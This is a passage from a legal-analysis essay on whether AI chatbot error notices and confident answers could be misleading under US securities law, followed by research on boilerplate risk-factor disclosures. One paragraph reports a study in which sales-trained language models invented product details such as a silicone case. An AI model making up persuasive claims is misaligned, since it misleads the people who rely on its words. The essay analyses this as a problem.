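Suppose the provider has measured an error rate of 18% and its notice still reads "The assistant can make mistakes." By analogy with *Funko*, the notice presents errors as a possibility when the provider knows that its customers get wrong answers every day. At that rate, if errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has about an 86% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.82¹⁰).

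The analogy is imperfect, however. Funko's warning and its problem concerned the same warehouse, whereas a chatbot notice appears under each new answer. That answer may well be right, so "can" is accurate for it. The wording differs too, because "we could have excess inventory" suggests that there is none yet, while "dogs can bite" doesn't suggest that no dog has bitten anyone. Most people would read the notice the way they read the sentence about dogs.

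Providers have a simpler reply, which is that every user already knows chatbots make errors, so nobody is led to believe otherwise. This seems to answer the claim that the notice hides the existence of errors. A regular user of a chatbot has probably caught it in a mistake, whereas a reasonable investor in 2022 had no way to know about the containers in Funko's parking lot.

But knowing that errors occur is different from knowing whether they affect one answer in fifty or one in five. Katten's review includes a similar case involving Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles. Hesai was shifting from sensors for driverless cars to cheaper ones for driver-assistance systems, and its prospectus warned that the cheaper sensors would reduce its profit margins. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York let shareholders sue because Hesai had not disclosed how large the existing gap in margins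 was. Chatbot users are in much the same position as those investors, who knew the direction of the risk but not its size.

It is less clear whether the notice would be misleading under *Hesai*. The prospectus in that case also advertised high margins as a strength, and the missing number made that claim misleading. Under *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. On its own, "can make mistakes" gives little or no impression of the error rate. The user on OpenAI's forum who thought it suggested isolated slips may be right about how people read it, but experiments would be needed to find out. The case against the provider would be stronger if the notice appeared beside a boast about accuracy.

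Securities law would probably not treat the notice by itself as a deception, but would consider it too general to protect anything else the provider says. Both results matter, because the hypothetical-risk theory alone would reward vagueness. Katten quotes an example that a New York court used, in which a caution that "input prices may rise next quarter" implies nothing about current prices, but a caution that the price of the main input may rise above $5 implies that it is currently lower. Similarly, a provider that warned "the assistant may be wrong on more than 10% of questions" would imply that the current rate is 10% or less. If the true rate were 18%, that provider would have misled its users, while a competitor with the same rate and a one-line notice would not have. To avoid punishing the more specific provider, a rule would have to remove the advantage of vagueness, either by giving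 the vague notice no protective effect or by requiring the measured rate next to it.

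## Opinions, half-truths and liability for misleading confidence

A provider can sound more confident than its evidence allows without making a forecast. It can say it believes its product is reliable, or mention a good test result and leave out a bad one. Securities law has rules for both. The rule on beliefs is more useful for AI because it covers what a company must have checked before saying it believes something.

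### When a belief misleads

Omnicare was the largest US provider of pharmacy services to nursing home residents, and it accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. When it offered shares to the public, it said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11. The funds expressly disclaimed any allegation of fraud and argued that Omnicare was liable simply because its belief was wrong.

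In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan rejected that argument. "The coffee is hot" expresses certainty, but "I think the coffee is hot" does not, so an honest speaker has said nothing untrue if the coffee turns out to be cold. A statement of belief can still make a company liable in three ways. Kagan illustrated them with a chief executive who believes that the company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market:

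- **The belief is not sincere.** The executive knows that the TVs only placed second.
- **The sentence contains a false fact.** The executive adds "because we use a patented technology", and the company uses no such technology.
- **The statement omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would assume.** The executive sincerely believes in the TVs but never looked at competitors' specifications, or has just heard from analysts that a rival product is better.

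The third way matters most for AI because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Kagan's main example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Investors know that such opinions can be wrong, but they expect the company to have made some meaningful inquiry and the opinion to fit what the company knows.

Kagan also set limits on this liability. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague has doubts, the company may leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Whether an omission is misleading also depends on context, including hedges, disclaimers, industry customs and the formality of the document. Investors who sue must identify the particular missing facts, which Kagan called "no small task". A company can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis for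 its opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not with this third route to liability. He thought an expert's opinion implies only that the expert made the inquiry they considered sufficient. He expected Kagan's test to invite a lawsuit whenever an opinion proved wrong, and he questioned whether even "In my highly tentative estimation" would be tentative enough.

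This disagreement matters for AI products because the industry has no settled standard for adequate testing. A provider that asked its assistant ten easy questions, and sincerely believed that was enough, would pass Scalia's test. It would probably fail Kagan's, which depends on what investors can reasonably expect. But Kagan's test also has a weakness. Industry custom is part of the context that shapes those expectations, so if every provider tests poorly, investors have less reason to expect better.

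*Omnicare* concerned Section 11, and the law firm Proskauer called its effect on fraud claims an open question at the time. The Second and Ninth Circuits have since applied it to claims under Rule 10b-5, where plaintiffs must also prove scienter. In March 2026, a federal judge in New York let investors sue the virtual health company Teladoc partly over an opinion about one business's growth prospects. *Guidance on Guidance Claims Featured in Securities Litigation* (Milstead and Foster, 2026) reports that the opinion left out critical contrary information that the speaker knew.

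Words like "we believe" still help defendants a great deal. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a suit over the AI features of GitLab, a software company. A California judge dismissed it in August 2025, in part because GitLab consistently wrote "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". Pao and colleagues conclude that such qualifiers are "an effective defensive tool". That may overstate their role in this case, since the plaintiffs' three witnesses could not name any feature that underperformed. Kagan warned that these "magic words" can preface nearly any conclusion, and under *Omnicare* they should not protect a company that had no basis for its belief.

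### "We believe it is reliable for legal research"

Suppose the provider of the fictional legal assistant puts this sentence in its registration statement. The sentence doesn't mention testing, but an investor would reasonably assume that someone had checked the assistant's answers to legal questions, just as Kagan's investor assumes that someone asked a lawyer.

The more specific a statement is, the more testing an investor can assume lies behind it. Kagan compared "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" with "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand", and thought the first implied a more detailed investigation. "We believe it is right on 95% of questions about federal procedure" would likewise imply a test with a result close to that number. "Reliable for legal research" implies less, but it does name a task, so a good score on a general knowledge test with a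 handful of legal questions would probably not be an adequate basis for it. The same words from a salesperson at a trade fair would imply even less.

The next question is which test results the provider could leave out.

| What the provider left out | Would the omission probably mislead? |
|---|---|
| It never tested the assistant on legal questions | Yes, because the investor assumes that it did |
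| Its own evaluators advised against selling the assistant for legal research | Yes, as with a company that ignores its lawyers |
| Its main legal test found 18 wrong answers to 100 questions | Probably, though "reliable" has no fixed meaning and the provider would argue that lawyers check everything anyway |
| One small test out of seven went badly | Usually not |
| A university found serious errors a month after the statement | No, if the provider had no sign of them when it made the statement |

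A better version of the assistant might be wrong on 4% of questions in six large tests and get 2 of 20 wrong in a small seventh test. A product with a true error rate of 4% would do at least that badly on 20 questions about one time in five, so the seventh result is much like the junior lawyer's doubts.

But the number of tests on each side can be a poor guide. If the six large tests used exam questions and the small one used real questions from law firms, the small one may be the best evidence of how the product performs in practice. Similarly, when Kagan sent the case back to the lower courts, she told them to consider the status and expertise of the Omnicare lawyer who had allegedly warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk.

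However, investors would first have to find out about the test. Lewis, Bongiorno and colleagues (2026) found in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* that courts let suits over AI claims proceed only when plaintiffs identify specific, verifiable statements about present conditions, along with internal facts from the same time that contradict them. A bad test result is such a fact, but it is usually in the provider's own files.

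### Half-truths and silence

The provider could also say nothing about reliability. Whether that is safer depends on the difference between pure silence and a half-truth, which is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out.

The leading case involves Macquarie Infrastructure, whose terminals stored liquids including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that its customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Investors argued that Macquarie had broken the SEC's Item 303, which requires companies to describe known trends likely to affect their results.

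In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can't bring a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b) just because a company failed to disclose something it had a duty to disclose. They also need a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission, which the rule doesn't cover, to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth, which it does cover, to the child telling them he had dessert.

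A provider that publishes nothing about its assistant's errors has stayed silent, which is different from telling a half-truth. Suppose instead that it writes, "We built the assistant to decline when it doesn't know the answer," and the assistant has a hallucination rate of 60%. The sentence could be a true account of what the engineers tried to do, but the assistant gives a wrong answer more often than it declines. A lawyer who read the sentence would trust the assistant's answers more than its hallucination rate justifies, so the provider has told a half-truth.

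Sellers of real legal tools have come close to this. According to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research products, Casetext had claimed that its product could eliminate hallucinations, and Thomson Reuters had claimed that its product could avoid them. The study found that the companies used "hallucination" inconsistently, in ways that might not match what users expect. For example, if a provider counts only invented cases as hallucinations, its claim can be true even if the tool regularly misstates what real cases decided.

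Under *Macquarie*, silence about error rates is even safer for a provider than a vague notice. The Court also declined to say when a statement becomes a half-truth, so a cautious lawyer might well advise silence. Securities law addresses this by requiring disclosure. Section 11 imposes liability for omitting facts that a registration statement must contain, and the SEC can enforce Item 303 itself. A ban on misleading claims about AI reliability would need similar disclosure requirements, because otherwise the providers with the worst results could stop reporting them.

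### Is "most trustworthy assistant" puffery?

Companies are not liable for puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a 2023 ruling on Upstart, which uses an AI model to match borrowers with banks. A federal court in Ohio held that calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was puffery, but that investors could sue over the claim that it had a "significant advantage" over models based on FICO scores, the standard US credit scores. Unlike the claim of magic, the claim of an advantage can be tested by checking whether the model predicts defaults better than a credit score does.

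On its own, the slogan "the most trustworthy assistant" is probably puffery, because trustworthiness has no agreed unit and any competitor could say the same. By contrast, the executive in Kagan's example made a "determinate, verifiable statement" by claiming the highest resolution, because resolution is a number. If the provider prints its slogan above a chart of hallucination rates, readers will take the slogan as a summary of the chart, which makes it much easier to challenge.

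Investors who sue over a statement that can be checked still need evidence that it was false. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had called its cars "safer than a human driver". A federal judge in Michigan dismissed the investors' claim over that statement because they had described erratic driving by the cars but had not compared it with how people drive, according to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025).

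In the same ruling, the judge let investors sue over the technical claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy" but not over "fully driverless". Law360 attributes the difference to what the companies had told investors. Cruise and GM had consistently explained that "fully driverless" meant that no safety driver sat in the car, and had disclosed that they used remote operators. Pao and colleagues infer instead that technical terms are riskier than plain English, which is less convincing because the companies also failed to get the claim over the plain-English phrase "the human out of the loop" dismissed. For an AI provider, the better lesson is to explain what "reliable" means wherever it uses the word.

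Puffery can protect even claims about a product's most important property. Milstead and Foster report that in March 2026 a federal judge in Illinois again held that Boeing's statement "the 737 MAX is safe" was too vague to support a legal claim, given the publicly reported crashes. An AI provider could make the same argument about "trustworthy", since chatbots' mistakes are also well known. But the protection has limits. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports on a Delaware ruling by Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick that a company can be liable for fraud if it falsely presents its AI as a working product to attract investment.

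### The product's own tone

In all these cases, a person at the company wrote or spoke the words, whereas chatbot users mostly read words that nobody at the company has seen. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot how long a client has to appeal an order, and it replies, "The deadline is 30 days. There are no exceptions." The real deadline is 20 days, and the client loses the right to appeal. The provider's tests had shown that only 75% of answers worded this confidently are right. Is the provider responsible for the confident wording as well as for the error?

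Legal scholars have mostly written about a neighboring problem, the provider's liability when a chatbot defames someone. But *Omnicare* supplies most of an argument about tone:

1. An answer without any hedge expresses certainty.
2. In law, the answer is the provider's statement.
3. A reasonable user assumes that this certainty has a basis, so that answers in this tone are nearly always right.
4. The provider knows that they are right much less often, or never checked.
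5. The difference is large enough to affect what a reasonable user does.
6. The provider has therefore misled the user by leaving it out.

The first step is Kagan's point about the coffee. The fifth is easy to show in this example, because a lawyer who knew that one in four firm answers was wrong would look up the deadline. Most of the dispute is about the steps in between.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a chatbot cannot "speak" in law, so either the user or the company must answer for its words. It would be odd to hold a lawyer responsible for the answer to an honest question. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that defamation law has never required defendants to have written or spoken the words themselves, only to have published them with the required state of mind. It argues that an AI company should be liable if a defective design led to the publication.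 Companies sometimes treat a chatbot's words as their own. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI issued a lengthy apology for antisemitic statements by its chatbot, Grok (Browning 2026).

Rule 10b-5 is stricter about who counts as the maker of a statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement's content and whether to communicate it. No one has more authority over the assistant's answers than the provider, but the provider could argue that no one has ultimate authority over any particular answer.

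Nobody at the provider has ever thought about this deadline, so nobody there can be insincere about it. That rules out the first of Kagan's three ways an opinion can create liability, but not the third, which concerns the basis for the statement. Here that basis is the provider's testing.

Companies have also called an algorithm's output their own opinion when it helped them. When a real estate agent sued in Connecticut over Zillow's algorithmic estimates of home values, Zillow argued that they were "Defendant's opinion", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The Seventh Circuit had accepted that such estimates are opinions in *Patel v. Zillow* (2019). But Law360's *Consumer Fraud Takeaways from 7th Circuit 'Zestimates' Ruling* stresses that Zillow had clearly labeled them as estimates, and warns that the answer may change if a seller intends buyers to rely on an opinion as fact. Zillow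 had also published how far off its estimates tended to be. An AI assistant that states a deadline without qualification doesn't label it as an estimate or give an error rate.

When an AI product makes a false statement, it is not obvious who had scienter, because software cannot intend to deceive in the legal sense. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying a model likely to produce false statements, or in failing to correct them after being notified.

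This moves the question to people who do have a state of mind, but it also changes what they must have known. Managers who saw the 75% figure knew that many firm answers would be wrong, though not that this one would be, and that should be enough. A jeweler who sells stones as genuine diamonds, knowing that a quarter of them are glass, can't defend himself by saying he didn't know which ones. The plaintiff's case is harder if the managers never saw any figure, because the plaintiff would then have to show that failing to check was itself reckless. Where the law requires only negligence, or no fault at all, the objection mostly disappears.

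The product generates each answer anew, so nobody reviewed the sentence before the lawyer read it, and the same question might get a more hesitant answer tomorrow. This is a good objection to treating every answer as a separate promise by the provider, but a much weaker one to treating the product's general tone as a promise. A company that trains a thousand sales agents to sound certain knows that they will sound that way, even though it doesn't know what any of them will say on a given call.

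Providers do shape their products in this way, by training chatbots on examples and ratings of good answers and giving them standing instructions about style. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model was trained to make better sales pitches. It shows how training can affect honesty without anyone writing a false sentence. In one example, the original model made no claim about what a case was made of. After one kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another it described the case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. This is evidence about false content, not tone, but the provider's role would be the same.

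Providers can also measure how training affects a model's confidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before the last stages of its training and less so afterwards. That test used the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show that OpenAI measured tone. Under *Omnicare*, failing to check doesn't automatically protect a provider, because a statement can also be misleading if the speaker didn't inquire before making it.

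A provider would argue that the disclaimer under an answer corrects its confident tone, since *Omnicare* requires courts to read a statement together with its disclaimers. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley doubt that a disclaimer would avoid liability for defamation. Many users will dismiss it as boilerplate, and OpenAI was advertising "Instant Answers" in app stores at the time. The law professor Eugene Volokh reaches a similar conclusion in *Large Libel Models*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy.

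That conclusion doesn't fully apply to the lawyer with the wrong deadline. The lawyer agreed to the terms and saw the notice every day, whereas someone a chatbot defames never agreed to any terms. The bespeaks-caution cases provide the better reply, that a general warning does not neutralize a specific assurance. The same notice appears under firm answers and hesitant ones, so it cannot help the lawyer decide which to check.

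The weakest step is probably the assumption that a reasonable user takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. If a chatbot sounds certain about everything, experienced users may learn to ignore its tone, which would make the tone something like puffery. Experiments can show whether users do this.

What a reasonable user may assume also depends on what the provider has promised. According to an article in the English legal magazine Counsel, the scope of a chatbot's duty in negligence will depend heavily on what its provider represents that it can do. A provider that advertises its assistant as reliable for legal research can hardly argue that lawyers should have ignored how certain its answers sounded. The argument about tone is therefore fairly strong for specialist products sold on their accuracy, and much weaker for a general chatbot that people also use for tasks such as writing poems.

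Legislators could avoid these difficulties by imposing a duty directly, so that nobody has to decide whether a tone is a representation. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call plausible, confident output that contains inaccuracies "careless speech", and argue that the law should require providers to reduce it.

Either approach could lead providers to hedge every answer, making the answers useless to the lawyer. Kagan dismissed a similar worry in *Omnicare*, reasoning that sellers have strong incentives to sell, and an assistant that is never sure of anything would lose customers. But the same incentives also encourage providers to make their assistants sound too sure. A rule about tone would have to require that firm answers be right more often than hesitant ones, which a provider can't achieve by hedging everything.

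## Evidence on boilerplate risk warnings in company filings

Every large public company in the US lists what could harm it in the "Risk Factors" section of its annual report. Critics complain that much of this section is boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear unchanged in almost any company's filings. Companies still write these general warnings, although courts have held for decades that they give a company little protection and the SEC tells companies to leave them out. Because the SEC puts the reports online, researchers have been able to test on a large scale whether investors learn anything from vague warnings and whether companies gain by writing them.

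### The rules of 2005 and 2020

The SEC originally required only companies offering securities to disclose risk factors, under a formal rule that Corporate Compliance Insights dates to 1982. In 2005 the SEC extended the rule to annual and quarterly reports, asking companies for "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". The requirement is now in Regulation S-K, the SEC's main collection of disclosure rules, where Item 105 requires companies to disclose material factors and discourages them from listing risks that could apply to any company.

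Paul Atkins, now chair of the SEC, supported the risk factor rule as a commissioner in 2005. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that the commissioners and staff had expected companies to write two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now, on average, one of the longest sections of the annual report.

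In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten risk factor sections by requiring a summary from any company whose section exceeds 15 pages. The accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California then examined 439 companies in the S&P 500 index. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 19% of them exceeded 15 pages, compared with the 40% the SEC had predicted. Thirty-two companies had cut their sections to 15 pages or fewer. But most of those that had to write a summary just repeated their long headings word for word, and 14 companies added a summary they didn't need.

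Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that the average risk factor section in the S&P 500 kept growing, from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (2026) describes further growth in the following filing season. Some of this growth may reflect a more dangerous world. But the rule requiring a summary of risks was also easy to satisfy, because a company could copy its own headings without deciding which risks mattered most.

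### How researchers measure boilerplate

A reader can usually recognize boilerplate, but a study of thousands of filings needs something a computer can count. Researchers have mainly used four measures:

- how much of the text a company repeats from the previous year
- how many specific names and figures the text contains
- how closely the wording resembles that of other companies in the industry
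- how long the section is, often compared with that of a similar company

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, developed the measure of names and figures. Their software picks out people, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. They then calculate

specificity = number of specific names and figures / total number of words

One study contrasts "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" with "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier". The first sentence has two names in nine words, while the vaguer one has none. Accounting students scored a sample of filings by hand, and their scores correlated highly with the software's.

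A name isn't always informative, though. One of the four words in "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a product name, so that warning could outscore a careful paragraph about the kinds of questions a chatbot tends to get wrong.

Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, measured how much a company's risk section resembled those of other companies by looking for common three-word phrases. A phrase counted as common if it appeared in 10% to 90% of the risk sections in an industry. A sentence counted as standardized if it contained at least ten common phrases, or if at least a tenth of its three-word phrases were common. On average, 55% of the words in a risk section were in standardized sentences. The threshold for calling a sentence standardized is low, so this doesn't mean that companies copied half of their warnings from each other.

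Specificity and standardization differ somewhat. Cazier and colleagues found a correlation of only 22% between standardized wording and a lack of names and figures. A company can copy a rival's paragraph and fill in its own names, or write an original paragraph that contains no details.

### What investors learn

In 2016, the IRRC Institute, a nonprofit that funded research for investors, reviewed the filings of 50 large companies. It found that the risk warnings were generic and gave investors little help in telling a company's serious risks from its minor ones.

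Studies of share prices are more favorable. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) used a dictionary of risk-related words to measure how much companies wrote about risk in the early years of the 2005 rule. Companies facing more risk wrote more, and they focused on the risks they faced. Companies with a lot of debt, for example, devoted more of the section to debt. Greater use of risk-related words also predicted that a company's shares would be more volatile and move more with the market, even after the researchers accounted for the shares' past behavior.

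Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences containing words associated with risk and uncertainty in about 28,000 annual reports from 1994 to 2007, and examined how the counts changed from year to year. When a company added such sentences, investors traded its shares more heavily around the filing date, and the price became more volatile. The link was weaker for changes specific to one company than for changes common to its industry, which Kravet and Muslu thought gave some support to the complaint that companies' own warnings tend to be boilerplate. Most of the reports predate the 2005 rule, so the result is less direct evidence about today's risk sections.

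The IRRC Institute's review and the price studies don't necessarily contradict each other. If companies with a lot of debt paste in six standard paragraphs about it, and companies with little debt paste in one, an investor can learn about a company's debt by counting paragraphs, even though every paragraph is boilerplate. A computer comparing thousands of filings will detect the difference, but someone who reads a single filing probably won't, because they don't know how many paragraphs are normal.

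Specific risk factors seem to tell investors more than generic ones. Hope and colleagues found that when a company's risk factors were more specific, its share price moved further, up or down, and its trading volume was higher in the three days around the filing of its annual report. They also compared the specificity of companies' 2006 risk factors with price movements around annual reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and found no link. This suggests that the result doesn't just reflect some permanent feature of the companies.

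However, this check doesn't rule out the effect of an eventful year. A company that has just lost its biggest customer has more names and figures to put in its report, and its share price might move a lot for other reasons.

Hope and colleagues also ran a test with analysts at Morgan Stanley, which is more useful because it concerns what readers could do with the information. Since 2007, the bank has required its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company alongside their main one. If an analyst understands a company's risks, a wide gap between those two valuations should tend to be followed by a large price surprise within 12 months. Hope and colleagues found this pattern only for companies with more specific risk factors. Those companies may simply be easier to analyze, but the result is what one would expect if specific warnings helped.

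Even when investors want specifics, companies have a reason to withhold them, because competitors can read them too. Companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote vaguer warnings, and the effects on price and trading volume appeared only among companies with little to lose. Hope and colleagues also found signs that investors value figures more than descriptions, and suggested that regulators ask for more figures. This gives some support to the case for AI providers publishing error rates.

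Changes in the text can also be informative. Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2023) found that the variance risk premium tended to fall when companies changed their risk factors. This premium is roughly the extra amount that investors pay in the options market to insure against large price swings, so its fall is consistent with the new text making investors less uncertain.

That finding can be consistent with Kravet and Muslu's result, because an investor can learn that a company is riskier than they thought and also become less uncertain about how risky it is. Similarly, a lawyer who finds out that an AI assistant gets 18% of questions wrong may trust it less but know much better what to expect.

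Many investors apparently miss the changes, though. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared companies' reports with the previous year's. Companies that had changed their wording had lower returns over the following months, especially if they had changed the risk factors. If investors had understood the changes when the reports were filed, prices should have fallen that day. Investors may also be losing interest in risk disclosures. According to Cazier and colleagues, a 2018 study by Beatty, Cheng and Zhang found that the market's response to unexpected risk disclosures had weakened in recent years.

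Boilerplate also seems to cost companies money when they first sell shares. In a 2019 Vanderbilt Law Review study of documents for initial public offerings, the law professor Jeremy McClane found that offerings with more boilerplate tended to be more underpriced. In an underpriced offering, the shares jump on the first day of trading, so the company could have sold them for more. A plausible explanation is that investors demand a discount when they can't tell what is distinctive about a company. But companies with little of substance to report may both use more boilerplate and be harder to value, so the boilerplate may not be the cause.

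### What judges and SEC staff accept

If vague warnings make it harder to raise money, companies must have another reason to write them. Cazier and colleagues studied the decisions of judges and SEC staff to look for that reason.

The researchers first read more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 on companies' motions to dismiss suits over forward-looking statements. In 409 of them, the judge ruled on whether the company's warnings were good enough for the safe harbor, and the warnings passed in 264 and failed in 145. Judges often gave more than one reason for their ruling.

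| Judge's reason | Number of times |
|---|---|
| **Warnings adequate** | |
| They met the requirement to warn of risks that could change the results | 94 |
| They were specific, detailed or tailored to the company | 57 |
| They included the risk that came true | 56 |
| No clear explanation | 47 |
| They were long or numerous | 30 |
| They resembled warnings that earlier courts had accepted | 13 |
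| **Warnings inadequate** | |
| They left out a material risk | 51 |
| They left out important facts and so were misleading | 46 |
| The company gave no warning with the statement | 35 |
| They were vague or boilerplate | 35 |
| The events they warned of were already happening | 20 |

In these opinions, judges write that specificity matters, but they faulted warnings more often for leaving out a risk than for being vague. Length can also help. In a case against Motorola, the judge approved of risk factors that were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". In a case against the data storage company Fusion-io, the court accepted warnings "virtually identical" to ones the Ninth Circuit had approved. Courts normally follow precedent, but doing so also makes it sensible for companies to copy approved warnings.

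Cazier and colleagues then tested whether the text itself predicted the rulings in 144 lawsuits from 2006 onward, adjusting for the company's size, risk, industry and location, among other factors. Judges were 7.6 percentage points less likely to find a risk section inadequate if its length was at the 75th percentile of the sample rather than the 25th. In the same comparison for vagueness, they were 13.7 points less likely to find the vaguer section inadequate. Industry-standard wording made no clear difference in court.

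By the study's estimates for 1996 to 2015, the odds that a judge would dismiss a lawsuit were about one-seventh as high if the judge had found the company's risk warnings inadequate.

SEC staff review companies' filings and send comment letters when they see a problem. In a sample of 33,725 annual filings, about 5% drew a letter concerning risk factors. Length made no clear difference to the chance of getting one, and vagueness made little or none once the researchers accounted for the other features. Companies whose wording was closer to the industry standard were less likely to get a letter, but only by about half a percentage point, which is still around a tenth of the average rate. Using wording that was common across the whole market made no difference.

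The SEC divides the work of reviewing filings among offices that specialize by industry, so its reviewers see many similar filings. Cazier and colleagues suggest that staff come to treat the typical filing in an industry as the benchmark. A company that wrote something unusual would then attract attention, even if it was following the SEC's own advice.

Staff mostly give that advice in the letters. In a random sample of 200 letters, they asked companies to be more specific 84 times. According to Hope and colleagues, for example, staff told Eagle Materials, a building materials company, that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". But staff also asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. A company that follows the letters will therefore tend to end up with a longer section.

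The court results cover only companies that investors had sued, and 144 lawsuits is a small sample for a statistical model with dozens of control variables. When the model also adjusts for the topics of the warnings, the link with length becomes weak, but the link with vagueness gets stronger. Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations may not be causal and that the longer or vaguer warnings may have been better in ways they didn't measure.

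Trouble at the company could also explain part of the result. A company that names a particular supplier in its risk factors probably does so because that supplier is already failing. If investors then sue, the judge may decide that the warning understated a problem the company already had. In that case, the supplier's failure would have led to both the specific wording and the lost motion.

Judges praised specific warnings 57 times, which seems odd if vague ones did better. This is probably partly because judges assess specificity differently from the way the software measures it. A judge may call a warning specific because it mentions the risk that came true, while the software counts names and figures. The result in court came mostly from names. A judge may therefore call "We may lose a key supplier" specific whichever key supplier fails, but the software would count no names in it.

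### Why lawyers write defensively

The provider of the fictional legal research assistant could put either of these warnings in its annual report:

- "Our assistant makes more errors on questions about state procedure than on questions about federal law."
- "Our assistant may produce inaccurate output for many reasons, which could harm our business."

A law firm would find the warning about state procedure far more useful than the vague one. But if the assistant starts inventing federal cases, customers leave and the share price falls, the vague warning arguably covers the problem and the one about state procedure doesn't. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the provider to publish the vague warning, or perhaps both along with many others. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy".

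Longer warnings can help protect a company in court, but if they make investors see it as riskier, investors will pay less for its shares. Cazier and colleagues cite Campbell's study as evidence of a higher cost of capital. Companies still have reason to add another generic paragraph, because it hardly changes this cost and leaving it out can decide a lawsuit. The people who draft the section also have a personal reason to be cautious, since shareholders will blame them for an omission that loses a case, but nobody is likely to trace a slightly lower share price to one added paragraph.

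Copying is also well organized. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that the firm keeps a database of risk factors to help clients draft their own. The firm also stores the SEC's comment letters, which lets it estimate how likely a client's text is to draw one. With a system like this, companies reuse each other's wording if it has survived review and drop it if it has drawn a complaint.

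Something similar would probably happen to AI notices if a court or regulator approved one, because every provider would have reason to adopt the approved sentence and not add to it. Even without such approval, the person who requested a notice for Mozilla's assistant was looking for the official wording. Telling providers to be specific would probably not prevent this. The SEC has told companies to be specific since at least 2005, but courts have apparently rewarded them for being generic.

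### How far boilerplate is meaningless

Risk sections as a whole are informative. Their length and subject matter reflect the risks companies face, and investors respond to them, at least on average. The claim that boilerplate is meaningless is closer to the truth for an individual generic sentence, which shows little more than that the company's lawyers thought the topic worth including.

Readers can get even that small amount of information only if filings differ between companies and they can see the differences. Professional investors can compare hundreds of filings and employ analysts to do it. Chatbot notices hardly vary, even between products with very different hallucination rates, so users can't learn from them which product is more reliable. The favorable results about risk factors therefore don't carry over to "can make mistakes", although a notice with figures might well have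 the advantages that Hope and colleagues found.

None of these studies examined whether a warning changes what an individual does. A share price can respond to a warning even if only a few well-informed investors read the filing, but AI users have no such price to rely on.

### The SEC's 2026 review

In February 2026, Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and asked what they were for. If management is supposed to use them to inform investors, the SEC or the companies could publish a shared set of general risks, such as new legislation, geopolitical conflict and natural disasters. The set would work like general terms and conditions for investing in securities. A company could refer to it and write only about its own specific risks.

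SEC Chair Paul Atkins suggested creating a new safe harbor if risk factors are mainly a defense against lawsuits. Under it, a company that failed to disclose the effects of a publicized event would not have made a material omission if the event was reasonably likely to affect most companies. Companies could then stop listing wars and pandemics as a precaution. In *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), Foley & Lardner wrote that the idea could help companies defend against lawsuits that follow widely publicized incidents, but noted that Atkins had left its boundaries and details open.

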